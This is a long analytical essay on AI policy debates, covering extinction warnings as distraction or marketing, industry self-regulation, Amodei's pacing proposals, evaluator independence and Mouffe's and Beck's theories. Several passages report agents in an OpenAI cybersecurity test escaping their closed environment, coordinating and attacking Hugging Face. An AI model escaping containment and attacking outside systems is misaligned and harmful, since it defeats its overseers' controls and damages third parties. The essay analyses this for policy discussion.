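| Technology executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Partly; academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the 2023 extinction statement | Unlikely; executives were already rich and powerful, and tobacco executives had similar influence while denying danger | It could, but companies in many industries ask for self-regulation |
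| Companies steer public debate towards future risks | Little evidence; Google's chief executive publicly called his own model's biased images "unacceptable" | Doubtful; whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using contracts to keep employees from reporting safety risks | To some extent, if companies also play down current harms |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | Doubtful; California and the Biden administration also acted on deepfakes, fraud and bias | No; California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

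They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but concede that the warnings could cause some distraction. Their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. Neither fact means they are wrong, but the events of 2026 change some of their answers.

The claim about investment is the weakest. Nobody has shown that the warnings caused the boom, and a boom doesn't necessarily lead anyone to neglect present harms.

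The claim about executives is stronger than Swoboda and colleagues allow, if it is widened to AI insiders in general. They are right that executives had power before anyone talked about extinction, but the warnings also affect whom journalists treat as an expert. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* points out that the frenzy of September 2026 began with the resignation of a junior researcher, Jacob Coxon, whose claims were years old. The essay quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complains that journalists are credulous towards people in the industry but ignore critics or put them in the "sceptics box". Yet Coxon was attacking his former employers and was not asking for self-regulation. By November Amodei was not asking for it either, since he had outlined a law.

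The claim that companies steer debate towards future risks has become much stronger. Swoboda and colleagues could fairly say in early 2025 that there was little evidence for it, but since September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly warned the public about dangers from systems that do not yet exist. Swoboda and colleagues also object that frightening people is a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened people may demand more of it, including for the AI already in use.

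Politicians sometimes write laws about future AI, as Sanders did with his bill to ban superintelligence. But one bill does not show that Congress would otherwise have spent that time on present harms.

The second premise is the weakest because it assumes that more attention to one danger means less for another. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence from Google searches and the funding of ethics organisations that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as concern about extinction rose. This counts against a large diversion of attention but doesn't rule out a smaller one, since interest in ethics might have grown faster without the warnings. Survey experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found no sign that reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms, but the warnings could still distract institutions.

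Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) support the distraction hypothesis but also provide some of the best evidence against it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* argues that debate about a hypothetical machine pushes aside questions about energy, water, labour and who owns data. It also reports that opposition to data centres became one of the most bipartisan issues of the November 2026 midterm elections, and that places from San Francisco to Thailand had temporarily halted construction. People were organising against a present harm while warnings of extinction filled the news.

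The hypothesis is most plausible where time or money is fixed. A legislative committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, and a grant spent on one problem cannot pay for work on another. Müller and Spielkamp, for example, think research on existential risk takes up so much of the funding for alignment (making AI do what people want) that researchers may neglect emotional manipulation by chatbots. Researchers could test this claim by tracing how alignment grants are spent.

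### Safety work as a substitute for law

A company can also use its safety work to resist regulation without mentioning extinction. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) applies to AI a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003, when he described how the makers of file-sharing software designed it to get around copyright law. Wu distinguished mechanisms of avoidance, which reduce the burden of an existing law, from mechanisms of change, which help to secure a more favourable one.

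Encryption is one of their examples of avoidance. A messaging company that cannot read its users' messages protects their privacy and also avoids the work of searching those messages when a court or regulator asks for them.

Yew and Judge's main example of change is evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. Several AI companies have promised to add safeguards if a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of ability. Yew and Judge think the companies defend this arrangement in two conflicting ways. The companies call the tests rigorous, so that voluntary promises based on them look sufficient, but also call the science of testing "nascent", so that a binding law looks premature. More research, some of it funded by the companies, then makes the voluntary system look more credible.

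They quote OpenAI, which urged the US government in 2023 to help the young science of evaluation mature. They also quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2024 that the state of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". He was responding to SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor later vetoed.

On SB 1047, Amodei accepted that the danger was serious and argued that nobody yet knew enough to write detailed rules about it. This complicates Kayser-Bril's contrast with tobacco, because he thinks AI companies have replaced the call for more research with talk of future danger, and Amodei combined the two.

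The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, sees a similar gap between what AI companies say and the laws they accept. It argues that the US government had let companies' expertise guide its approach to AI safety, citing the testing agreements that a government institute signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Yet much of the industry fought SB 1047, which AI Now describes as a narrow bill that would have required basic documentation and review from only the largest companies.

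Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques fail. An evaluation can find a real danger and also help a company argue against a law. Their evidence is mostly what companies wrote, so it is better at showing how the argument works than how often it succeeds. Amodei has changed his position since then, as the law he outlined in November 2026 shows.

### Danger as advertising

Luccioni and LaCroix make the fullest case that the industry profits from fear of its own product. They begin with the sociologist Stanley Cohen's model of a moral panic, from *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). In that model, the media exaggerate a fairly minor incident. Politicians and other public figures, whom Cohen calls moral entrepreneurs, condemn a group as a threat to society's values. Experts offer explanations and remedies, and the authorities respond with punishment, surveillance or new laws, which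 often outlast the panic. The accused, or "folk devils", are usually marginalized people, and blaming them distracts from the deeper causes of public anxiety.

Luccioni and LaCroix say the panic about AI differs from a typical moral panic in two ways. The people spreading it are the chief executives, leading scientists and investors of the companies that make AI, rather than outsiders. And the folk devil, or supposed threat, is an imaginary, enormously capable version of a commercial product rather than a group of people. So the industry warns that its creation may destroy humanity while asking for capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules to build the product before China does. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the warning works as marketing because it makes the technology seem powerful and inevitable.

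Their use of Cohen depends on a judgement about how dangerous AI is. They define a moral panic as outrage far greater than the objective harm. If AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone, strong public alarm is proportionate and is not a moral panic. Cohen's model can describe how the warnings spread, but it cannot show that they are exaggerated.

The argument that warnings sell the product also fits some speakers better than others. Amodei and Altman sell AI, but Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about AI's dangers, and some campaigners want to ban superintelligence. Investors might still conclude from Hinton's and the campaigners' warnings that AI is powerful, but that would be a side effect rather than the purpose.

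Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings can advertise the technology's extraordinary power. A company that only wanted to advertise could instead promise cures for cancer, as the heads of AI companies also do, and that would be less likely to make anyone demand a ban. But a warning may be the more convincing advertisement, because people expect a company to boast.

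*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a critical paper on how AI executives write about the future, examines an essay in which Amodei explained why he had said little about the benefits of AI. He worried that companies that praise its benefits can sound like propagandists, and he said he was put off by AI leaders who talk as if they were prophets leading people to salvation. The paper presents this explanation as a way of exempting himself from criticism of hype before engaging in it. The passage shows that he thought about how his words would sound, but not whether he wanted to avoid propaganda or write more persuasive propaganda.

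Some critics avoid the question of motive by treating promises and warnings as one story. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that promises of salvation and warnings of apocalypse together make artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) seem urgent and unavoidable, whether or not anyone can build it. Prospect's essay likewise argues that boosters and doomers differ less than one might expect, since both proclaim the technology's awesome power.

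This may be right about the effect on an audience, but it makes the advertising claim hard to test. If saying that AI will cure cancer and saying that it may kill everyone both count as advertising, then nothing a company could say about powerful AI would be evidence against the claim. Critics would need to show that warnings change what investors or customers do, and explain why a company would advertise its rivals' AI as much as its own. One possible answer is that the company is advertising itself. Müller and Spielkamp point out that safety research lets AI companies look responsible while they avoid accountability for more immediate harms.

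### Who is responsible when an agent acts

The attack on Hugging Face is the best example for the third claim, that the warnings draw attention to machines and away from the people responsible for them. *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, objects to the vocabulary of the reports. It argues that industry leaders exaggerated what the technology can do by calling the programs "agents" that exchanged "messages" on a "message board". In its view, this language hid the actual problem, which was that OpenAI had run a cybersecurity test with poorly defined limits, and the test's designers were supposed to keep the programs off the internet.

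Luccioni and LaCroix make the same complaint in legal terms. They argue that talk of rogue and autonomous agents made a security failure at OpenAI look like a strange quirk of behaviour, when people could have judged it by the familiar standards of cybersecurity and product safety. Yew and Judge expect a related problem when companies use AI to supervise other AI. If no person checked the system, it becomes harder to say who is liable when it goes wrong, and people may overlook the many workers it still depends on.

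Grammar can encourage this way of thinking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France". Verbs like "says", which experts also use, cast the program as a speaker and may lead readers to assume that it has intentions.

The columnist goes too far in dismissing the programs as pseudo-autonomous bits of code. By the column's own account, they got out of a closed test environment, coordinated with one another and attacked a website outside the test. That can be alarming even to someone who doubts that they understood anything. Freire and colleagues offer a more useful term, "agentic tool", for a system that can pursue a goal with some independence while people set its objectives and decide where to use it. The term does not imply human motives or moral responsibility. On this description,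 the programs did something nobody had asked for, and OpenAI was still answerable for running them.

The false-agency claim is therefore strongest when it concerns blame. Amodei's account of the attack supports it. He described the agents' actions in vivid detail but gave less attention to OpenAI's decisions, and he rejected the idea that the attack was one company's failure because he thinks any developer moving this fast could have a similar accident. But a warning of catastrophe does not have to hide the people responsible. The coalition that wrote to the Senate warned of extinction and accused the companies of negligence in the same letter.

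### A difficulty for the protesters

Luccioni and LaCroix also see a danger for their own side in the word "AI", which they argue does not refer to any one thing. People use it for computing methods, particular models, finished products, data centres and fictional machines, and often switch between meanings without noticing. At the protests they describe, some posters showed killer robots, others showed surveillance cameras, and others gave figures for chatbots' water use.

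Luccioni and LaCroix argue that protesters who treat all of these technologies as a single enemy called AI strengthen the idea of a single powerful agent that threatens society. The companies promote the same idea, so the protests may help to advertise it. Companies can also use the word "AI" to defend one technology with the merits of another. For example, executives cite the promise of "AI" for the climate to justify building data centres for large language models, yet most of the programs that help with climate research are far smaller and use much less energy.

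They recommend that critics name the system, the company that runs it and the harm it does, and use existing law on negligence, consumer protection and competition where it applies. Campaigns against data centres already do some of this, because each campaign concerns a particular site, owner and local electricity grid. Jones and Pull The Plug also reject the extinction story and focus on everyday harms instead.

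Being specific could divide opponents of AI, a drawback that Luccioni and LaCroix do not discuss. A campaign against "AI" can unite an illustrator who has lost work, a family living beside a gas turbine and a student who fears extinction. If each names a different system and company, they may find that they want different laws.

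## The case that the warnings are needed and the rules bind the largest companies

People who warn of catastrophe think the existing laws that Luccioni and LaCroix recommend apply too late. They want governments to require precautions in advance, because they think AI companies have too little reason to take enough of them on their own. They also think politicians will act only if the public understands the danger.

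### Why a company may spend too little on safety

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that society needs guardrails to keep AI innovation from creating too many negative externalities, which is what economists call the costs a business imposes on outsiders.

In a hypothetical example, an AI company is worth $100 billion. Each year there is a 1% chance that its model causes a $2 trillion catastrophe, which would bankrupt the company. A safeguard costing $2 billion a year would halve that chance.

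| | The company | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $100 billion | $2,000 billion |
| Expected yearly loss without the safeguard (1%) | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected yearly loss with the safeguard (0.5%) | $0.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Yearly benefit of the safeguard | $0.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Benefit minus the $2 billion cost | −$1.5 billion | +$8 billion |

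The safeguard is well worth its cost for society, but the company's shareholders would lose money by paying for it. Courts cannot change this by awarding higher damages, because the company cannot pay more than it owns.

Companies have some commercial reasons to be careful. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's safety work also made its models more reliable and controllable, which helped it win large corporate customers. In his November essay, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top". The externality argument therefore applies mainly to precautions that customers and recruits do not notice, or that take time a company feels it cannot spare.

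Competition leaves AI companies little time, and even Karpf (2026), a sharp critic of Amodei, accepts this part of his case. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* describes a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investors as likely to produce the worst outcomes.

Countries can face the same problem. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two players. The players' choices depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, both players would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the article, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would hurt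 it more, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect.

If the model is right, warnings could make an agreement possible by persuading a rival that it too has a lot to lose. But the model also implies that agreement becomes harder when the players expect a larger prize. A warning that stresses AI's power could therefore make a rival more or less willing to agree.

### How likely a catastrophe has to be

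The numerical example assumed a probability of 1%, but nobody knows the real figure. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that governments and scientific institutions should take the danger seriously anyway. He bases this on the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

The rule follows from comparing costs. Suppose a $10 million investigation would certainly prevent a disaster if one were coming. If the disaster would cost $2 billion, the investigation is worth the money when the probability of disaster is above 1 in 200. For a $2 trillion disaster, the threshold falls to 1 in 200,000.

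Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude comparison. With roughly 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is about 1 in 10 million per flight. He thinks the risk of a disaster that threatens the species should be no higher than that. The comparison is crude partly because it is unclear whether one "flight" for AI would be a training run, a released model or a year of the whole industry's work.

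Price was replying to a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argues that people who want to dismiss an extinction risk need much stronger evidence than people who want to examine it, because wrongly dismissing it would do so much harm. Emergency doctors similarly accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price accepts that leading experts disagree about the danger.

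One objection is that almost any invented disaster could be given priority if it were large enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story about a stranger who demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. Even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify handing it over. Price replies that people have to rely on experts to screen out baseless claims, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

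These replies deal with most imaginary disasters, but the second depends on experts' estimates, which Price admits are imprecise and contested. His rule also supports less than some campaigners want. It justifies investigating a danger, which costs little and so needs far less evidence than an expensive licence or a ban. The rule applies to the remedies too. A safety regime that gave a few people permanent control over everyone else would also be a catastrophe, so even a small chance of it is worth investigating.

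### Why the duties fall on the largest developers

By itself, the externality argument supports regulating small companies more strictly than large ones. A company worth $1 billion that could cause the same $2 trillion disaster would have an expected yearly loss of only $10 million. Advocates exempt small companies because they think such companies cannot build a model that dangerous.

Anderljung and colleagues made this case in July 2023. Several of the paper's 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and others were at universities and think tanks. They used "frontier AI" for highly capable general models that could endanger public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They thought such models needed rules of their own for three reasons:

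- Dangerous abilities can appear without the developer expecting or noticing them.
- Developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once people are using it widely.
- Models can spread quickly through theft, leaks, copying or open release.

They proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and a way of enforcing both. They suggested starting with models trained with a very large amount of computing power, but said this definition was not precise enough for a law. Since training at that scale is expensive, a compute threshold would exempt most AI companies.

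They thought governments should require a licence only for the riskiest work, and only if weaker measures would not be enough. They considered a licence for releasing a model and also one for developing it, because a thief could steal a model before its release. They also warned that regulation can increase the power of established companies, and said governments should design rules to prevent this.

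Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a compute threshold can become outdated, because what a system can do increasingly depends on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, as well as its training. They would regulate the large companies themselves, as American law does with banks and insurers. That would make the exemption for small companies more secure, but it would miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time. In its legislative proposal, it suggests reviewing the thresholds every year and eventually replacing them with tests of what a model can do, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

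### What Amodei has proposed

Amodei asked for progressively stricter rules during 2026. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was no longer enough, and he based his proposal on the American aviation regulator. Any model above a compute threshold would need outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only because of these dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism.

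In September he added the three steps. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the evaluators in the first step would have desks, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether a company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, and could publish unfavourable findings.

The second step is an agreement among developers in democratic countries. In an example from *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, a developer whose model can break into software at a certain success rate would have to obtain safety certifications before going further. Developers might also limit their computing power or their use of AI to improve AI. American courts can treat an agreement among rivals to restrict output as illegal whatever its purpose, so Amodei asked for government mediation or waivers from competition law.

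The third step is global, and The New Indian Express describes four levels of it, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. One level is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which Amodei compares to the Cold War treaties that limited nuclear missiles. The article objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering everyday questions.

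The Il Foglio opinion article *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) notes that the first step binds only the company that makes the promise, while the other two also bind its competitors. It questions the need for a global agreement to stop agents escaping from a badly configured test, and suggests secure test environments, quick reporting of incidents and full liability for negligence. These measures would suit the attack on Hugging Face, but they would do less about the danger Amodei worries about most, a stronger model that gets past precautions its developer thought adequate.

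His November outline of a law goes further than the June proposal. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before selling it. State agencies or licensed outside testers would run the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to build its successors. The government could stop training if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety.

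Two parts of the outline would deny large companies benefits they might otherwise seek from a federal law. States could still pass stricter rules in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both parts, but adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned.

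### Which rules leave small companies free

The legal publication Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should spare smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. Whether a rule spares them depends on its design and on whether they want to grow.

| Proposal | A small company using or building modest AI | A newcomer trying to reach the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at frontier developers | Free | Must admit evaluators once it counts as a frontier developer |
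| Testing above a compute threshold | Free | Must pay for tests when it trains its first large model |
| An agreement among developers on the pace of progress | Free | May have to accept limits that its larger rivals negotiated |
| A licence to develop frontier models | Free if the threshold is high | Needs permission before it starts |
| Limits on the open release of powerful models | May lose free models that it builds on | Cannot win users by giving such a model away |
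| A ban on superintelligence | Free | May compete only below the banned level |

The table applies only if legislators set the thresholds sensibly. Requiring a licence for every general-purpose model, for instance, would also burden many companies in the first column.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article, predicts that such rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle". That is exaggerated for a start-up that sells, say, accounting software, because most of the rules would not apply to it. It is more plausible for a company that wants to compete with Anthropic or OpenAI, because it would have to pay for tests and evaluators before it had much revenue. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies to lower this cost. A law could also exempt newcomers until their revenue grew, but a dangerous model from an exempt developer would then go unchecked.

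Limits on open release are the hardest rules to confine to large companies. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, who wanted licensing to stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. The duty would fall on the developer, but small companies that run or adapt such a model would lose access to it. Even without an explicit limit, a testing law could discourage open release, because regulators would have good reason to demand more proof of safety for a model that nobody can withdraw after release.

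### Whether fewer developers would be safer

People who fear a catastrophe disagree about how much concentration they should accept to prevent one. One argument for having fewer developers is that each additional one adds risk. Suppose each developer independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. With three developers, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. With ten, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A smaller group may also find it easier to agree to slow down.

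Mowshowitz comes close to accepting this trade. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he writes that steering AI safely necessarily means "enabling some group of people to have some collective mechanism" for doing so. He admits there are reasons to worry about this and wants people to work out the best way to do it. He is defending concentrated control over AI's direction, but does not say there that the market should have fewer companies.

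Amodei himself gives one of the clearest warnings about concentrated power, writing in his June essay that AI could enable "a surprise seizure of power by a range of dangerous actors". A fully automated army of drones might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse, and an AI system could piece together the intimate details of every citizen's life. He therefore wants autonomous weapons to be accountable to courts, legislatures and senior human officers. On this view, preventing rogue AI by giving a few people control of all powerful AI could cause a different catastrophe.

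Amodei partly acknowledges a tension in his position. In November he wrote that his race to the top works better when Anthropic leads, because it then has more influence over other companies, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That would make an agreement easier for the leading companies to accept, but it would also keep already powerful companies powerful. Karpf asks who should set the pace and would rather not entrust Amodei with so much power.

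Other campaigners think Amodei's plans would not prevent a catastrophe. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, objected that the June essay dealt with the release of powerful AI when the world needs to restrict its development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that after the November essay, Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, repeated that Congress must outlaw AI too powerful for people to control. Such a ban would deny the most powerful systems to every company, including today's leaders. But a worldwide ban would need a strong authority to enforce it, and somebody would have to control that authority.

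Some supporters of restraint want their own side to be more open about such costs. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says these costs could outweigh the benefits of the available ways to restrain AI, even while a significant risk from misaligned AI remains.

The danger depends on more than the number of developers. Three companies may be less dangerous if courts, evaluators and legislators can overrule them. The arithmetic for fewer developers also depends on how they behave. If a dominant company becomes careless because no rival can embarrass it, its chance of causing a catastrophe will rise above 1%.

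### Who would know enough to regulate

All these rules work only if someone outside the companies can tell whether a model is dangerous. Critics such as R Street argue that officials would have to learn this from the companies they regulate. Among supporters of regulation, Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without enough expertise is easier for an industry to capture, and Amodei agrees that regulators often lack the information they need. They propose giving regulators other sources of knowledge.

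The most direct form of outside evaluation is a public agency with its own experts. It would need a lot of money to compete with AI companies for staff. The hosts of ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast about AI, discuss the $10 million available to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and the "monopoly on trust" they think METR, a non-profit evaluator, has. They conclude that no arrangement for outside evaluation will last without legislation.

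A government could also rely on independent auditors. Anthropic's legislative proposal would require each large developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. A developer might still look for a lenient evaluator, so the proposal includes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers.

Evaluators' independence is also hard to establish. The American Conservative's article on Amodei says that METR takes no money from AI companies but receives some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, who is Amodei's sister. The article also says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A regulator that relied on these evaluators' results would have to take such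 ties into account, although they do not show that any evaluation was dishonest.

Embedded evaluators could see more than an auditor who reads a company's reports. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a bank supervisor works for an authority that can punish the bank, while a private evaluator like METR can only report what it finds. Mowshowitz says the companies are already giving evaluators less access than promised because they want to protect their trade secrets. He also worries that a company could write risk reports that satisfy the law but reveal little. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and kept another as its real policy.

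Anderljung and colleagues also recommend legal protection for whistleblowers, employees who give safety information to the authorities. An employee may know about a problem that the company left out of its reports. But whistleblowing is unreliable, because an employee has to notice the danger, understand it and be willing to risk a career to report it. Officials also have to know enough to judge whether the information is true.

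To limit regulatory capture, Anderljung and colleagues suggest that governments bring many interest groups into writing the rules, rotate officials between jobs, and make former regulators wait before they work for the companies they regulated. The waiting period would make it harder for a company to reward a friendly official with a job. It could also discourage AI researchers from joining the agency, since they might have to give up well-paid work in their own field when they left.

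## What theories of political conflict and of risk say about the debate

Even if a regulator had enough experts to measure what a model can do, someone would still have to decide how much danger people should accept and who should pay to reduce it. Technical experts have no special authority over those choices. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe and the sociologist Ulrich Beck wrote about such decisions long before ChatGPT. Mouffe asks how a democracy can live with conflicts that no argument will settle, and Beck studied the dangers that industry and science themselves create.

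### Enemies and adversaries

Mouffe (2005), in *On the Political*, argues that political questions force people to choose between conflicting alternatives, so experts cannot solve them as technical problems. She adds that people take part in politics as members of groups, and that every "we" needs a "they" to define itself against. She takes this idea from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who supported the Nazis. Schmitt thought a dispute was political when it divided people into friends and enemies, and he saw no place for such divisions inside a state. Mouffe thinks a democracy can accommodate them if it changes their form.

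Mouffe calls a conflict between enemies antagonism. Each side wants to destroy the other and treats its demands as illegitimate. In agonism, the form she favours, the two sides are adversaries who expect never to agree but accept each other's right to take part. In *The Democratic Paradox*, Mouffe (2000) says adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what those words require. They can compromise, though she regards a compromise as a pause in the conflict.

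Her model is a parliamentary vote, which the writer Elias Canetti described as a battle in which both sides have given up killing. The losers accept that they lost without deciding that they were wrong.

Mouffe distrusts claims of neutral consensus because every agreement shuts out some alternative, and calling an agreement simply rational hides that choice. She thinks voters who see no real alternative among the main parties look for one outside them. In the 2002 French presidential election, the two leading candidates, Jacques Chirac and Lionel Jospin, had very similar policies, and the far-right Jean-Marie Le Pen eliminated Jospin in the first round. The left had also split its vote among several candidates, so the similarity may not have been decisive.

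In the AI debate, each side often calls the other deluded or corrupt. Jacob Coxon accused the companies of gambling with people's lives, and David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. Both remarks are harsh, but that alone doesn't make them fail Mouffe's test. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, a 2026 study of hostile language, points out that agonistic politics can be passionate as long as people uphold their opponents' right to participate. An accusation of corruption may also be true, and in a democracy people need to be free to make it.

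Accusing opponents of delusion or self-interest does harm when it replaces an answer to their arguments. It lets people dismiss warnings of catastrophe without examining the evidence for the danger, or dismiss sceptics without considering their objections. Mouffe makes a similar argument about the diplomatic sanctions that fourteen European governments imposed on Austria in 2000, after a populist party joined its government. She thinks moral condemnation spared those governments from asking why voters had left the established parties. Critics who see the AI warnings only as marketing likewise avoid asking why more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed one.

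Electra's *agonistic democracy and populism* explains that people who reject the basis of democracy itself still count as enemies under agonism, which does not require others to tolerate them. Someone planning to seize power with AI would be an enemy in this sense, but someone who wants to ban superintelligence or abolish every AI safety rule would not.

### Extinction as a cause above politics

Nobody wants humanity to die out, so preventing extinction can look like a goal above politics. Leading experts disagreed about the danger of extinction from AI, but in September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that governments would ignore the "expert consensus" on it at their peril. The following month, more than a hundred organisations complained to the British prime minister that industry voices were dominating the discussion of AI.

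Agreeing that humanity should survive leaves most policy questions open. Amodei's managed pace, Lifland's pause and Sanders's ban are all meant to prevent a catastrophe, but each would burden different people in different ways, including patients who might have to wait longer for a cure.

Mouffe borrows a warning from Schmitt, who wrote that a state fighting in the name of humanity claims the word for itself and denies it to its opponent, who then looks like an outlaw. An AI company could gain the same advantage by presenting its preferred rule as the defence of humanity. A competitor who objected to the cost of an audit would then seem to oppose human survival. This could happen even if the company sincerely believed in the danger.

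But survival is unlike most political goals, because every other goal depends on it. Conflict between political adversaries requires people to be alive, so anyone who values agonism has a strong reason to prevent extinction. That reason justifies giving the danger priority, but any particular remedy remains open to challenge.

### Who defines the risk, who proves it and who pays

Beck published *Risk Society* in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. He argued that modern societies had long fought over the distribution of wealth but would increasingly fight over the dangers of producing it. These dangers are manufactured risks, such as pollution and radiation, rather than natural ones, such as earthquakes. According to Mouffe, Beck saw them as unplanned side effects of successful modernisation.

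Beck used the phrase "organised irresponsibility" for a system in which many organisations contribute to a harm and the rules let each of them escape blame. One of his examples was a German lead-crystal factory whose emissions damaged a town and made residents ill. The source was obvious, but three other glassworks nearby released the same pollutants, which counted in the factory's favour. The judge offered to drop the charges in return for a fine of 10,000 marks.

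AI could create the same difficulty. One company may train a model, a second may build an agent with it, and a third may run the agent. If the agent does damage, each company can blame the others. The Hugging Face attack was simpler because OpenAI both made and ran the agents.

AI companies announce the danger themselves, as Kayser-Bril observed in his comparison with tobacco. This makes AI different from Beck's typical cases and gives the companies more influence over how everyone else understands the danger.

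Beck called the rules that govern disputes over risk "relations of definition", by analogy with Marx's relations of production. Just as Marx asked who owned the factories, Beck asked who had the power to define a risk, and the same question can be asked about AI.

| Beck's question | Common answer today | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what counts as dangerous? | Developers, in their voluntary safety policies; legislators, where a law lists dangerous uses | A law would name the dangers, and outside testers would look for them |
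| Who has to prove it? | In the United States, usually the people who fear or have suffered harm | Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going further |
| What counts as proof? | Mostly tests that developers choose or help to design | Independent evaluators would apply common standards |
| Who pays for the damage? | The victims, unless they win in court and the company can afford the damages | Careless developers would remain liable, possibly with compulsory insurance |

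The answer to the first question largely determines which harms a regulator can prevent. A model that discriminated against job applicants could pass every test in Amodei's June proposal, because the proposal covers only the four dangers he listed. The EU's AI Act lists recruitment and access to education among its high-risk uses, and developers will have to assess systems for those uses before selling them. Both lists reflect a choice about which people to protect before they are harmed.

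The sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished risk from danger. People run a risk when they may suffer from their own decision, and they face a danger when the decision is someone else's. Training a more capable AI model is therefore a risk for the company that decides to do it but a danger for people with no say in the decision, and more safety testing would not change that. This helps explain why those people might object to a very small chance of disaster that the company's managers find acceptable.

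Public debate also influences who defines a risk. Vulpe, Rughiniș and colleagues, in *AI and cybersecurity*, used Beck's theory to analyse articles in the technology magazine WIRED. They found that its editorial choices favoured technical solutions and often marginalised ordinary people and non-Western voices. One magazine cannot represent the whole press, but the finding shows how a debate about a danger can leave out some of the people who face it.

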